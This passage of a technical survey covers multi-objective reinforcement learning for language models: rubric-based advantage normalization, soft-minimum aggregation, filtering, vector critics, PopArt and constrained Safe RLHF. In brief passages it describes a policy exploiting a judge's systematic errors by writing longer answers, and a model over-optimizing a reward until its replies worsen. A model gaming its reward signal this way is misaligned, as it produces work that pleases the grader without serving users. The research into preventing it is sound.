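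Neither order of normalization rewards a policy for putting the dose and the warning in the same answer. In large groups, both orders' objectives depend only on how often the policy meets each criterion. If half the answers meet both criteria and half meet neither, each objective has the same value as if half met only the first and half only the second. Telling these policies apart requires a non-linear rule for combining the criteria within each response.

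Such rules are awkward in many reinforcement learning tasks, where rewards arrive at every step and most algorithms rely on adding them up. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the ideal outcome is a total of 3 on each of two objectives. A step that earns (0, 3) followed by one that earns (3, 0) reaches the ideal, so the Tchebycheff function gives the total a value of 0. Applying the function to each step and adding the results gives −3.03 instead. Rubric training avoids this problem because the judge scores the complete response once.

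### A soft minimum

RVPO normalizes each criterion separately, as GDPO does, but then replaces the average of the normalized scores with a soft minimum:

$$A_i = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-k z_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is response i's normalized score on criterion j, K is the number of active criteria, and k is the risk coefficient, a positive number that the designer chooses. The result approaches the mean of the scores as k approaches 0 and the lowest score as k grows. The method then rescales the result over the batch.

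Two responses with normalized scores of (2, −2) and (0, 0) both have a mean of 0. With k = 1, the first gets an advantage of $-\ln\left((e^{-2}+e^{2})/2\right) = -1.33$ and the second gets 0. A small improvement on the first response's failed criterion would raise its advantage 55 times as much as the same improvement on its strong one.

For small k, the soft minimum is close to the mean minus k/2 times the variance of the response's scores across criteria, which explains the method's full name, Reward-Variance Policy Optimization. The approximation is poor when scores are far apart. For scores of 2 and −2 with k = 1, it gives −2, while the soft minimum is −1.33. *RVPO* also tests a version that subtracts the variance directly. The soft minimum always rises when a score rises, but this version can fall. With a variance coefficient of 1, raising a response's scores from (1, −2) to (2, −2)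 lowers its result from −2.75 to −4.

The soft minimum can also favor balance. In the captioning example, no positive weights could rank R first, because P and Q were each much stronger on one reward. The soft minimum with k = 1 ranks R first, with −0.03 against −0.60 for both P and Q.

In the limewater group, the soft minimum reverses the ranking that separate normalization produced:

| Response | Normalized c1 and c2 | Mean | Soft minimum, k = 1 | Hard minimum |
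|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | +1.00, −0.58 | +0.21 | −0.07 | −0.58 |
| B | −1.00, +1.73 | +0.37 | −0.37 | −1.00 |
| D | −1.00, −0.58 | −0.79 | −0.81 | −1.00 |

B falls below A and C because its worst score is lower than theirs. The hard minimum goes further and ties B with D, although B met a criterion that D failed and even the plain total separates them.

B's failure on c1 counts for more than A's failure on c2 only because half the group met c1 and a quarter met c2. In a group of 16, failing a criterion that the other 15 responses meet gives a score of −3.87, while failing one that a single response meets gives −0.26. The soft minimum therefore gives more weight to failures that most other responses avoided than to failures on criteria the policy rarely meets. This suits a criterion like a safety warning that most answers include, but does little for a difficult skill that most answers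 lack.

RVPO thus favors even scores over uneven ones, and the risk coefficient k sets how strongly. The right value of k is hard to know beforehand. In single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, raising k from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204 on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts with expert-written rubrics, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave zero. In repeated runs at three model sizes, RVPO with the 0.5-to-2 schedule had a higher average score than GDPO.

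### When the lowest score is an error

A rule that gives the most weight to the lowest score also gives more weight to a judge's false failures. *RVPO* tests this by corrupting the verdicts at one position in the rubric, where a 3-billion-parameter model was regularly weakest. It reverses each verdict there with 50 percent probability, which makes the criterion's results random.

Under the soft minimum, the corrupted criterion received 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 2.10 times under the hard minimum. A mean would give it exactly an equal share. When the judge instead turned a quarter of the passes into failures, the criterion received 1.06 times an equal share under the soft minimum and 1.17 times under the hard minimum. These figures are averages over five runs, with k rising from 0.5 to 2.

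Before the corruption, the policy's weakest criterion received 1.01 shares under the soft minimum and 0.92 under the hard minimum. Neither rule gave it much extra weight, which supports the point about hard criteria. Random verdicts probably attracted more weight because they produced clear failures in groups where most responses had previously received the same verdict.

The extra weight did no measurable harm. HealthBench scores changed by less than 0.01 in either direction. But the errors were independent across responses, so the policy could not learn to exploit them. A judge that wrongly fails every short answer would be a harder test, because the policy could pass by writing longer answers.

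### Training on one class of criteria at a time

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* trains on one class of criteria at a time instead of combining all the criteria in one update. The five classes are accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. In each stage, the reward is the weighted average of the verdicts in that stage's class, and GRPO normalizes it as usual. Using fixed classes also solves the practical problem that the criteria change from prompt to prompt.

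The theoretical argument is that averaging the classes reduces the variance of the reward. Let $\beta_m$ be class m's share of the total weight. If every class reward has variance $\sigma^2$ and every correlation between classes is below some $\rho < 1$, the paper proves that

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) < \sigma^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_m \beta_m^2\right) < \sigma^2$$

The theorem's assumption of equal variances matters. If two uncorrelated classes have variances of 0.25 and 0.01, their equally weighted average has a variance of 0.065, more than six times the smaller one. The five measured variances were between 0.16 and 0.20, so the assumption is reasonable there. But GRPO rescales the reward, so the theorem doesn't explain why alternating would help.

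On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, alternating scored higher than the summed reward at all four model sizes, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Summed reward | Alternating classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 |

It was also faster, because the judge reads only one class of criteria at a time. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a training step took 120 seconds instead of 260.

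The order of the classes affected the results. One version chooses each stage by training briefly on every class and continuing with the one that gives the best score. When these trials used 30 percent of the data, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.746, compared with an average of 0.712 for random fixed orders. Training took about 30 percent longer. The search still used each class three times in 15 stages, so only the order changed.

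Alternating keeps classes of criteria separate within a stage, so good communication can't offset a wrong fact in the same update. It still adds up the criteria within each class, so it doesn't preserve which ones a response met. Gains in one class can also offset losses in another over time, because a loss of accuracy during a communication stage isn't penalized until the next accuracy stage.

The method also replaces the declared balance between classes with equal training time. Each class gets the same number of stages, although 4,536 of the 5,000 HealthBench prompts have instruction-following criteria and only 1,491 have accuracy criteria. If the steps were very small, a full cycle would produce nearly the same update as normalizing each class separately and adding the results with equal weights. The experiments compare alternating only with a summed reward, so they don't show whether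 alternating is better than normalizing each class separately.

### Leaving out responses with mixed scores

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, start from GDPO's normalized scores and remove responses on which the rewards disagree. Their hard filter drops any response with a positive score on one reward and a negative score on another. A softer filter keeps a response if enough of its advantage survives the addition:

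$$\frac{\left|\sum_j w_j z_{ij}\right|}{\sum_j \left|w_j z_{ij}\right|} > \tau$$

The ratio is 1 when all the scores have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. Most experiments with this filter use a threshold τ of 0.8. The method also multiplies each prompt's update by the share of its responses that the filter kept.

In the limewater group, A, B and C each met one criterion and failed the other. Their ratios are all 0.27, so both filters remove them and keep only D, which met neither. The update makes D less likely without directly making any of the better answers more likely, and it shrinks to a quarter of its size because only one response in four remains.

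Filtering does not recover the signal lost when opposing scores cancel, although Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that it stops the cancellation. A response with scores of (2, −2) already has an advantage of zero, so removing it changes nothing. When the cancellation is partial, the filter also discards the remaining signal. For example, a response with scores of (2, −1) has an advantage of +1, which the hard filter sets to zero.

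The results are still slightly better than GDPO's. Tool-calling models trained with rewards for correct calls and longer reasoning had these average accuracies over five runs:

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | Hard filter | Softer filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.46% | 50.89% | 52.96% | 52.36% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 61.24% | 61.57% | 62.88% | 62.35% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 57.05% | 55.44% | 58.79% | 58.79% |

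The hard filter beats the better baseline by 1.3 to 1.7 points, but its own results have standard deviations of 1.6 to 5.0 points. With a third reward, for format, the hard filter was less accurate than GDPO on the smallest model, and the softer filter beat GDPO by 0.5 to 2.1 points. On a task with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, the hard filter raised the average score from 5.76 to 5.81 on one model and from 5.60 to 5.70 on another.

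This kind of filtering would be much harder to use with rubrics. On yes-or-no criteria, a response passes the hard filter only if it meets every active criterion or none. If there are ten independent criteria and half the responses meet each one, about 0.2 percent of responses pass. The softer filter keeps the same 0.2 percent at 0.8 and 11 percent at 0.5. Filtering therefore strongly favors learning from uniformly good or bad responses and ignores the differences among the rest. When criteria conflict, it may remove the response that best balances them.

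### Restoring a weak capability's advantage

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* introduces Rubric-Structured Reinforcement Learning (RSRL), which checks for differences that are lost in an average. It sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups (channels) and, where possible, links the channels to six general capabilities, such as assessing evidence or explaining mechanisms. Before each update, the policy generates four extra responses per question. RSRL combines their scores with results from earlier questions to identify the weakest channel.

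Each response then has an advantage $T_i$ on the weakest channel and an average advantage $B_i$ over all channels. The difference $R_i = T_i - B_i$ is the part that the average hides. RSRL removes half of whatever overlap this difference has with the average, which gives $R'_i$, and adds the rest back:

$$H_i = B_i + \lambda\, r\, \frac{R'_i}{\lVert R' \rVert}$$

The reference scale r keeps the correction in proportion to the existing advantages. The strength λ increases as the channel gets weaker, up to 0.45. In an example from the paper, a group of eight responses contains two of each kind. The last two columns show the advantages after a final normalization, with λ at its maximum.

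| Weakest channel | Other channel | Average only | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1.41 | +1.19 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.76 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.76 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | −1.19 |

The average ties the two middle rows, and the correction separates them in favor of the weak channel. A safeguard accepts the correction only if it settles a tie or disagreement in the weak channel's favor, moves the advantages towards that channel overall, and stays within a size limit. The correction also may not reverse the order of any two responses that the average and the weak channel rank the same way.

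Before the final normalization, the corrected advantage within a group is still a weighted sum of the channels. In the example, the weak channel counts 4.5 times as much as the other. RSRL therefore preserves a distinction on the channel it selects, but does so by favoring whichever capability is weakest. It can't reach balanced responses that every weighted sum ranks below other responses, and it can give an optional skill more weight than an essential one.

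The paper tests the correction by removing it and training again. On 128 development questions, the final score of the weakest capability fell from 49.43 to 42.21 and the overall score from 55.40 to 48.48. Both scores were then lower than those of a simpler baseline that normalizes each criterion separately and averages the results, which reached 47.06 and 54.31 on the same questions. The remaining parts of the method, which include prompting the policy towards its weak capability during sampling, may work badly without the correction, or results may vary considerably between training runs.

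The complete RSRL method beat that baseline by 2.4 points on the weakest capability and 1.1 points overall, and by 0.1 to 2.6 points on four science benchmarks. Both methods used eight responses per question for updates, but RSRL also generated four more for diagnosis and changed the sampling as well as the advantages. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the combined changes than for the advantage correction alone.

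## Separate value estimates for each objective

GRPO and the methods built on it compare a response with other responses to the same prompt, while the older approach compares it with a critic's prediction. A critic can predict either the total reward or a vector with one entry for each objective. Each entry comes either from its own network or from its own output, called a value head, on a shared network. Vector critics, which are much older than rubric rewards, keep the objectives separate until the training code combines the advantages for each objective.

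### From subagents to value heads

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent built from several subagents, each with its own reward. For every possible action, each subagent reports a Q-value, which is its expected future reward if the agent takes that action now. A central arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

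Whether separate value estimates work depends on how the subagents learn. Under Q-learning, a subagent values a state by its own best next action. Under Sarsa, it uses the action that the whole agent takes next. Russell and Zimdars show that Sarsa leads to a globally optimal policy, while separate Q-learning doesn't.

Suppose a robot can enter a room that holds an apple and a pear but can carry away only one. One subagent earns a point for apples and the other for pears. Under Q-learning, each subagent's value for the room is 1, because it is calculated as if the robot will pick that subagent's fruit. The sum is 2, so the robot chooses this room over another that reliably gives each subagent 0.75, or 1.5 in total, although the first room can yield only 1. Russell and Zimdars call this error an "illusion of control". Under Sarsa, the two values for the first room add up to 1, so the robot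 correctly chooses the second.

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, accept this error in exchange for faster learning. Their architecture, HRA, replaces the subagents with heads on one neural network. Each head learns the value of one reward component, and the agent acts on the sum of these values. They argue that a component's value is easier to learn than the total's because a component often depends on only a few features of the situation.

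The small test of Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) uses a 10-by-10 grid with fruit on 5 of 10 possible locations. HRA has one head per possible location. A deep Q-network (DQN) used for comparison has the same network but trains only the summed output. HRA learned clearly better. Giving each head only the agent's position and its own fruit improved HRA further, while the same restriction made DQN worse.

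The larger test is the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where every pellet, fruit and ghost has its own value estimate. The table gives final scores for games that all start the same way and for games that start from a random point in a human player's game. A3C, a standard method with a single critic, gets the same object maps as input.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 2,423 | 589 |
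| Best earlier method | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

Unlike A3C, HRA also used hand-designed rewards for reaching each map location, with about 1,800 value functions in all, and special heads for exploration. The scores therefore show what decomposition can achieve with a lot of knowledge about the task, but they don't isolate the effect of the separate heads.

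Separate heads alone didn't balance the objectives either. In one version, the score climbed to about 10,000 and then fell. When few pellets remained, the sum of their values was too small to outweigh the penalties for approaching ghosts, so the agent avoided ghosts instead of finishing the level. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by normalizing the combined value of the point-scoring heads to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost penalty from 1,000 to 10.

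*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes a successor to HRA that corrects the illusion of control by having all heads evaluate the same next action, the one with the highest summed value.

### Value decomposition in actor-critic methods

Actor-critic methods train a policy and a critic together, which is closer to how language models learn. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) shows how to give the critic in these methods one output head per reward component. Each head learns from its own component, and the policy update uses the weighted sum of the heads' outputs.

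They tested the recipe on soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for controlling simulated robots, in eight environments. The simplest version did significantly worse than ordinary SAC, partly because of how it applied a safeguard against overestimation. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions, but the simplest version took the lower prediction separately for each component. If one critic predicts 3 and 1 for two components and the other predicts 1 and 3, both predict a total of 4, but the component-wise minimums add up to only 2. Using all the predictions from the critic with the lower total avoids this.

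The other cause was interference between heads, since training one head can disrupt features that another needs. MacGlashan and colleagues used an existing method, CAGrad, which adjusts each step to help the component that is improving least. With both changes, the decomposed version slightly outperformed SAC overall. It did much better on a difficult walking task, but they were not aiming for that improvement and make no general claim about when to expect one.

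### Computing the advantages

In policy-gradient training, each objective has its own temporal-difference error. This measures how much better or worse the next step turned out than the critic had predicted:

$$\delta_t^k = r_t^k + \gamma V_k(s_{t+1}) - V_k(s_t)$$

For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt and the tokens written so far, $r_t^k$ is the reward on objective k at step t, and $V_k$ is the critic's prediction of that objective's future reward. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

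Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) then adds up the present and later errors for each objective:

$$A_t^k = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}^k$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage uses only the next prediction, which has little noise but inherits the critic's mistakes. With $\lambda = 1$, it uses the whole observed outcome, which has more noise but doesn't depend on later predictions. The last step combines the objectives:

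$$A_t = \sum_k w_k A_t^k$$

The policy update uses $A_t$ in the usual clipped objective, and each head learns from its own reward. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) describes these steps for a skateboarding robot, with separate critics for pushing rewards, gliding rewards, and rewards that help transfer the skill from simulation to a real robot. It also normalizes each advantage before the policy update.

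The calculation is simple with a rubric because all verdicts arrive at the end of the response. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage on criterion k is the verdict minus $V_k(s_t)$. Suppose the critic's predictions for the limewater prompt match the group's pass rates, 0.5 and 0.25. At the first token, A and C each get +0.5 and −0.25, for a total of +0.25. B gets −0.5 and +0.75, which also total +0.25, and D's total is −0.75. These totals equal the advantages from centring the summed reward, so B is still tied with A and C.

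### Why a vector critic can give the same advantage

The tie is not a coincidence. Let the total reward be $R_t = \sum_k w_k r_t^k$, and suppose all objectives share the same policy, discount and GAE parameter. The exact value of the total reward is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l \ge 0}\gamma^l \sum_k w_k r_{t+l}^k \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right] = \sum_k w_k V_k(s)$$

because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the rewards are correlated. Adding up the weighted temporal-difference errors gives

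$$\sum_k w_k\delta_t^k = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = \delta_t$$

GAE multiplies every objective's errors by the same factors, so

$$\sum_k w_k A_t^k = \sum_{l \ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l} = A_t$$

With exact critics and fixed weights, predicting the objectives separately therefore gives every token the same advantage as predicting their total. MacGlashan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for Q-values. The separate Q-learners in the fruit example don't satisfy this equality because each estimates values under a different policy, and the sum of several maximums can exceed the maximum of the sum.

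Inexact critics can also satisfy the last two equations, as long as the single critic's prediction equals the weighted sum of the separate ones. This happens, for example, if each prediction is a linear function of the same fixed features and least squares fits them all to the same data, because fitting the total then gives the same result as adding up the separate fits. A vector critic can make a difference only through how a neural network learns or through a departure from the proof's assumptions.

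### Estimation error

In HRA's fruit task, the gain came from how the values were learned, not from a change in the correct values. HRA performed best when its heads learned the values of a policy that moves at random. By the same argument as above, these values add up exactly to the random policy's value for the total reward. A DQN with the same network, trained on that total, therefore had the same correct values to learn but performed worse.

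Separate value heads receive more information from each attempt. If a response meets one of ten one-point criteria, a critic that predicts the total is trained only on the score of 1. Ten separate heads are trained on the result for each criterion, which may help the shared network learn useful features.

But separate predictions can add error. Suppose each of ten value heads has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error in their sum then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a single critic whose error has a standard deviation of 0.2 would give a better baseline. Decomposition helps only if the objectives are so much easier to predict separately that the summed error is smaller than the single critic's.

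*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trains an image generator on three rewards, which measure how well an image matches its prompt, how much people would like it, and whether it contains the requested objects. A critic with a small head for each reward led to better results on all three than a critic with one shared output. This comparison probably overstates the advantage over an ordinary summed reward, because the shared output had to fit rewards with different meanings and scales, while a critic of their weighted total would have a single consistent target.

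### Discounts, changing weights and diagnosis

Separate critics can use different discounts, which breaks the proof's assumption that $\gamma$ is the same for all objectives. A robot may need to look a second ahead to avoid jerky movements but a minute ahead to avoid falling. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of its value with a discount of 0.99 and in full with a discount of 1. A single critic with one discount can't discount the objectives differently. Separate discounts are less useful for a rubric because its verdicts all arrive at once.

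A stronger reason to keep the values separate is that the weights may change. Each head's prediction doesn't include the weights, so a designer can change them without making the predictions out of date. A critic that predicts the weighted total would have to learn a new target after every change.

MacGlashan and colleagues use separate value estimates in a walking task where an untrained agent falls far more often than it moves forward. The agent can get stuck standing still because the penalty for falling dominates its early decisions. They started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, which significantly increased early forward progress over ten runs. Separate estimates would also suit rubric methods that reduce a criterion's weight as the policy masters it. But the estimates describe only the current policy, so the designer can't use them to predict what the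 agent would do after training with new weights.

The separate heads also help to find faults. In a simulated spacecraft landing, MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, even though the reward was getting closer. The simulator waits many steps before it gives the reward, and the agent's observations didn't include how long the craft had been still. Adding that information made the predictions much more accurate. With a single critic predicting the total reward, the problem could have been hidden among the other rewards.

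They also measure each component's influence on a decision by removing the component and seeing how much the update to the action changes. With a weighted sum, the change is the component's own weighted gradient. A component can therefore have a large value but almost no influence if its reward is nearly the same whatever the agent does. The same is true of a rubric criterion that every response meets.

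Designers can use separate values to explain an agent's behavior as well as correct it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues compare two actions by their values on each type of reward and look for the smallest set of differences that explains why the agent prefers one.

### Normalizing the advantages of several critics

Robotics researchers already combine separate critics with separate normalization. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) trains a robot to get up from different positions. Its many reward functions fall into four groups, for completing the task, moving in a suitable style, regularizing the movement, and staying upright afterwards. Each group has its own critic, and the policy update uses

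$$A = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{A_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that group's advantages over the batch. Here the division by $\sigma_i$ changes the relative weights, so the result differs from that of a single critic even if every prediction is exact. The rewards within each of the four groups still form an ordinary sum, so their relative scales continue to matter.

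The paper reports that a single critic had great difficulty learning effective movements. This result supports the complete method but doesn't show whether the separate predictions or the normalization mattered more, because moving to several critics introduced both.

Other robotics papers group rewards differently. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses separate critics for walking, controlling the arm, and the timing of foot contacts. The timing reward is sparse compared with the others, so it could easily have little effect in a raw sum. *APEX* (2025) trains a legged robot with one value head for completing the task and another for imitating natural motion, each with a weight of 0.5 after normalization. *PUMA* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to cross obstacles, using three critics to separate dense rewards from a sparse one for placing both front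 feet correctly.

Normalizing over a batch scales a criterion's advantages by the same factor on every prompt, while normalizing within each prompt's group uses a different factor for each. Suppose a yes-or-no criterion applies to every prompt, the critic predicts each prompt's pass rate exactly, and the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.45 over the batch. After batch normalization, the advantage for passing is 2.2 higher than for failing on every prompt. With GDPO's normalization in groups of 16, the gap is 2.0 when half the group passes and 4.1 when only one response does. Normalizing over the batch also prevents a tiny difference on one prompt from being scaled up to the size of a large one, provided that the criterion varies more on other prompts. But if a criterion varies little on every prompt, dividing by its batch standard deviation still magnifies the differences.

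Some roboticists avoid dividing each component. According to *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025), doing so would erase the relative scale of the rewards. The paper centres each component's advantage and divides all of them by one number:

$$\frac{A_t^k - \mathrm{mean}(A^k)}{\mathrm{std}\left(\sum_j A^j\right)}$$

The method divides each component by the standard deviation of the components' sum over the batch. Adding the normalized components therefore gives the same result as normalizing their sum, apart from a small constant in the paper's denominator. The method keeps the components separate to handle conflicts between their gradients, and it preserves the designer's balance between large and small rewards.

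### Keeping large rewards from dominating the critic

Differences in reward scale also cause problems in the critic. If one objective's rewards are 100 times as large as another's, its squared prediction errors can be 10,000 times as large. If the objectives share a network, the one with larger rewards then mostly determines which features the critic learns.

PopArt, which *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced, solves this by normalizing what the network learns to predict. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets. The network learns the normalized target and converts its output $g(x)$ back to the original units:

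$$\tilde Y = \frac{Y - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma\,g(x) + \mu$$

Each time $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, PopArt also adjusts the last layer so that $f(x)$ stays the same. Suppose the network outputs 0.5 when the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 10, which is a prediction of 25. If the mean and standard deviation change to 30 and 20, the same output would give a prediction of 40. PopArt changes the output to −0.25, so the prediction remains 25.

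*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested the method on Catch, a simple game, using the actor-critic algorithm A2C and multiplying the rewards by different constants. The scores are averages over 12 runs.

| Reward multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt rescued learning with very large rewards but didn't help with very small ones, where both versions scored about as well as random play.

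With several objectives, each head needs its own mean and standard deviation. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) applies PopArt this way. It also finds that the Adam optimizer seems to cancel much of the difference in scale when there is only one head. Adam can't balance several heads this way because in the shared layers it receives only their combined gradient. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trains a walking robot with a six-head critic, uses a simpler method, rescaling reward components to between 0 and 1 using their minimum and maximum.

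PopArt's effect on how much each objective counts in the policy update depends on how the training code computes advantages. If the code first converts the predictions back to their original units, the effective weights don't change. Using the normalized values, as *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) does to train one agent on many tasks, equalizes the objectives' weights as well as helping the critic.

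### Preferences as limits on change

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presents MO-MPO, a method that lets the designer state priorities without knowing the scale of any reward. Each objective gets a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far it may move the policy, instead of a weight. This movement is measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ.

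It learns a separate Q-value $Q_k$ for every objective, always for the policy that is actually acting, which avoids the illusion of control. For each objective, it then finds an improved distribution over actions:

$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right)$$

Actions with higher values become more likely, and the method chooses $\eta_k$ to keep the average KL divergence from the old policy within $\epsilon_k$. Supervised learning then fits one new policy to all these distributions, with a further limit on how much the policy can change in total.

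Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. Objective 1 gives the first action a value of 1 and the second a value of 0. With a limit of 0.1, its improved distribution gives the first action a probability of 0.72. If the values were 100 and 0, $\eta_1$ would be 100 times as large and the probability would still be 0.72. Objective 2 gives the second action the higher value and has a limit of 0.01, so its improved distribution gives the first action a probability of 0.43. The policy that best fits both distributions is their average, which gives the first action a probability of 0.57, so the objective with the higher limit has more influence on the policy.

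For small limits, MO-MPO is close to separate normalization. The KL divergence is then about half the variance of $Q_k/\eta_k$, so meeting the limit exactly gives

$$q_k(a \mid s) \approx \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\left[1 + \sqrt{2\epsilon_k}\;\frac{Q_k(s,a) - V_k(s)}{\sigma_k}\right]$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of $Q_k$ over actions, averaged over states. The fraction is a normalized advantage, and $\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}$ acts as its weight. Doubling an objective's influence therefore takes about four times the limit.

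Because of this similarity, MO-MPO shares a weakness of dividing by the standard deviation. If an objective's values barely differ between actions in any state, $\eta_k$ shrinks until the objective still uses its full allowance. Averaging over states provides some protection, since small differences in one state have little effect when other states have large ones.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that their approach outperformed weighted sums on several difficult control tasks, in simulation and on real robots. They also report that it found all the Pareto-optimal policies in a standard test problem. The tasks have only a few objectives, all of which apply in every state, so the results are weak evidence about rubrics with many changing criteria.

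### Helpfulness, harm and limits for language models

Language models have had separate critics since at least 2023. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a model to be helpful while keeping harm below a threshold. A reward model scores helpfulness and a cost model scores harm. Each has its own advantage from GAE, and apart from clipping, which applies to each part separately, the policy follows

$$A_t = \frac{A_t^{r} - \lambda A_t^{c}}{1 + \lambda}$$

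Here $\lambda$ is the weight on harm, not the GAE parameter. It rises when the average cost exceeds the threshold and falls when the cost is below it. At $\lambda = 1$ the two parts count equally, and at $\lambda = 4$ harm has 80 percent of the weight. The penalty for moving away from the original model is split evenly between reward and cost, so its strength doesn't change with $\lambda$.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this pairing of a reward critic and a cost critic as the usual design in safe reinforcement learning. The pairing is useful because the weight $\lambda$ changes. At any fixed $\lambda$, an exact critic of the combined reward would give the same result, but a single critic would have to learn a new target whenever $\lambda$ changed. The designer also doesn't need to know the relative scales of the two models, because $\lambda$ adjusts until the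 average cost reaches the threshold.

Two later methods keep the separate advantages. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same scheme to models that read images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing weight with a fixed penalty, which takes effect only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the threshold.

The same approach can stop a model from pursuing a reward too far. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with a reference reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent. Raising either reward improved the replies up to a point and then made them worse. They therefore set each reward's target near that point and learned the weight on each reward during training.

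In Moskovitz and colleagues' most successful version, a reward below its target gets a positive weight and a reward above it can get a negative one, while a separate objective keeps the model close to its original behavior. This is possible only because the training code has an advantage for each reward. They found that the critic's early predictions were too inaccurate to show whether a target had been met, so they used the observed rewards instead.

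Over five runs, two of the constrained methods scored higher than training with a fixed weighted sum, and the better one still performed well when training lasted three times as long. The evaluation used other automatic measures of text quality instead of human ratings. A third method that also limited each reward did less well and trained less stably. The results therefore depended on how a method used separate advantages, not just on whether it had them.

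More recent work puts several value heads on a language model. *One Model for All* (2026) trains Llama 2-7B with a separate value head for each reward, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, so that a single model can follow different preferences among them. It scales each reward by a running mean and standard deviation before training. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) keeps one head per preference and passes the vector of advantages to a negotiation step, which can produce an update that no fixed weighted sum would give.

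A "multi-head critic" doesn't necessarily estimate a separate value for each objective. In *CDE* (2025), all the heads predict the same reward, and the method encourages the model to explore where their predictions disagree.

### The cost of a critic for rubrics

Most of a critic's parameters are in the network beneath the heads. The critic for a language model is usually a copy of the model itself, as *Le Critique* (2026) notes, so ten separate critics for a 7-billion-parameter model would have 70 billion parameters to train. Each head in *One Model for All* has two layers as wide as the model's internal representation, which is about 17 million parameters for Llama 2-7B. Ten such heads would add only about 2.4 percent to the size of one critic.

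GRPO avoids the burden of even one critic. *Le Critique* attributes the move away from critics to the work of maintaining a second model, and adds that critic-free methods often outperform those whose critic fits poorly.

For rubrics, the harder problem is again that the criteria change with the prompt. In *CoCA* (2026), for example, every question has its own rubric. The number of criteria also varies. Even in the most uniform part of an instruction-following dataset, which *Autorubric* (2026) uses, the rubrics have between 4 and 9 criteria. A value head has to learn what its criterion means, unlike the numbered slots used for GDPO, which only hold verdicts, and it can't learn this from the prompt and response alone.

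One solution is to give the critic a value head for each fixed category of criteria, like the classes in alternating training. Each head then has a stable task, but it learns to predict only the total score for its category, not the score on each criterion.

Another option is to give the critic the criterion's text as input. *Le Critique* studies critics that receive information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution or the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. This information doesn't bias the update as long as it doesn't depend on the response being scored. The text of a criterion meets this condition, so a single head could estimate the chance that the unfinished response will satisfy whichever criterion it is given.

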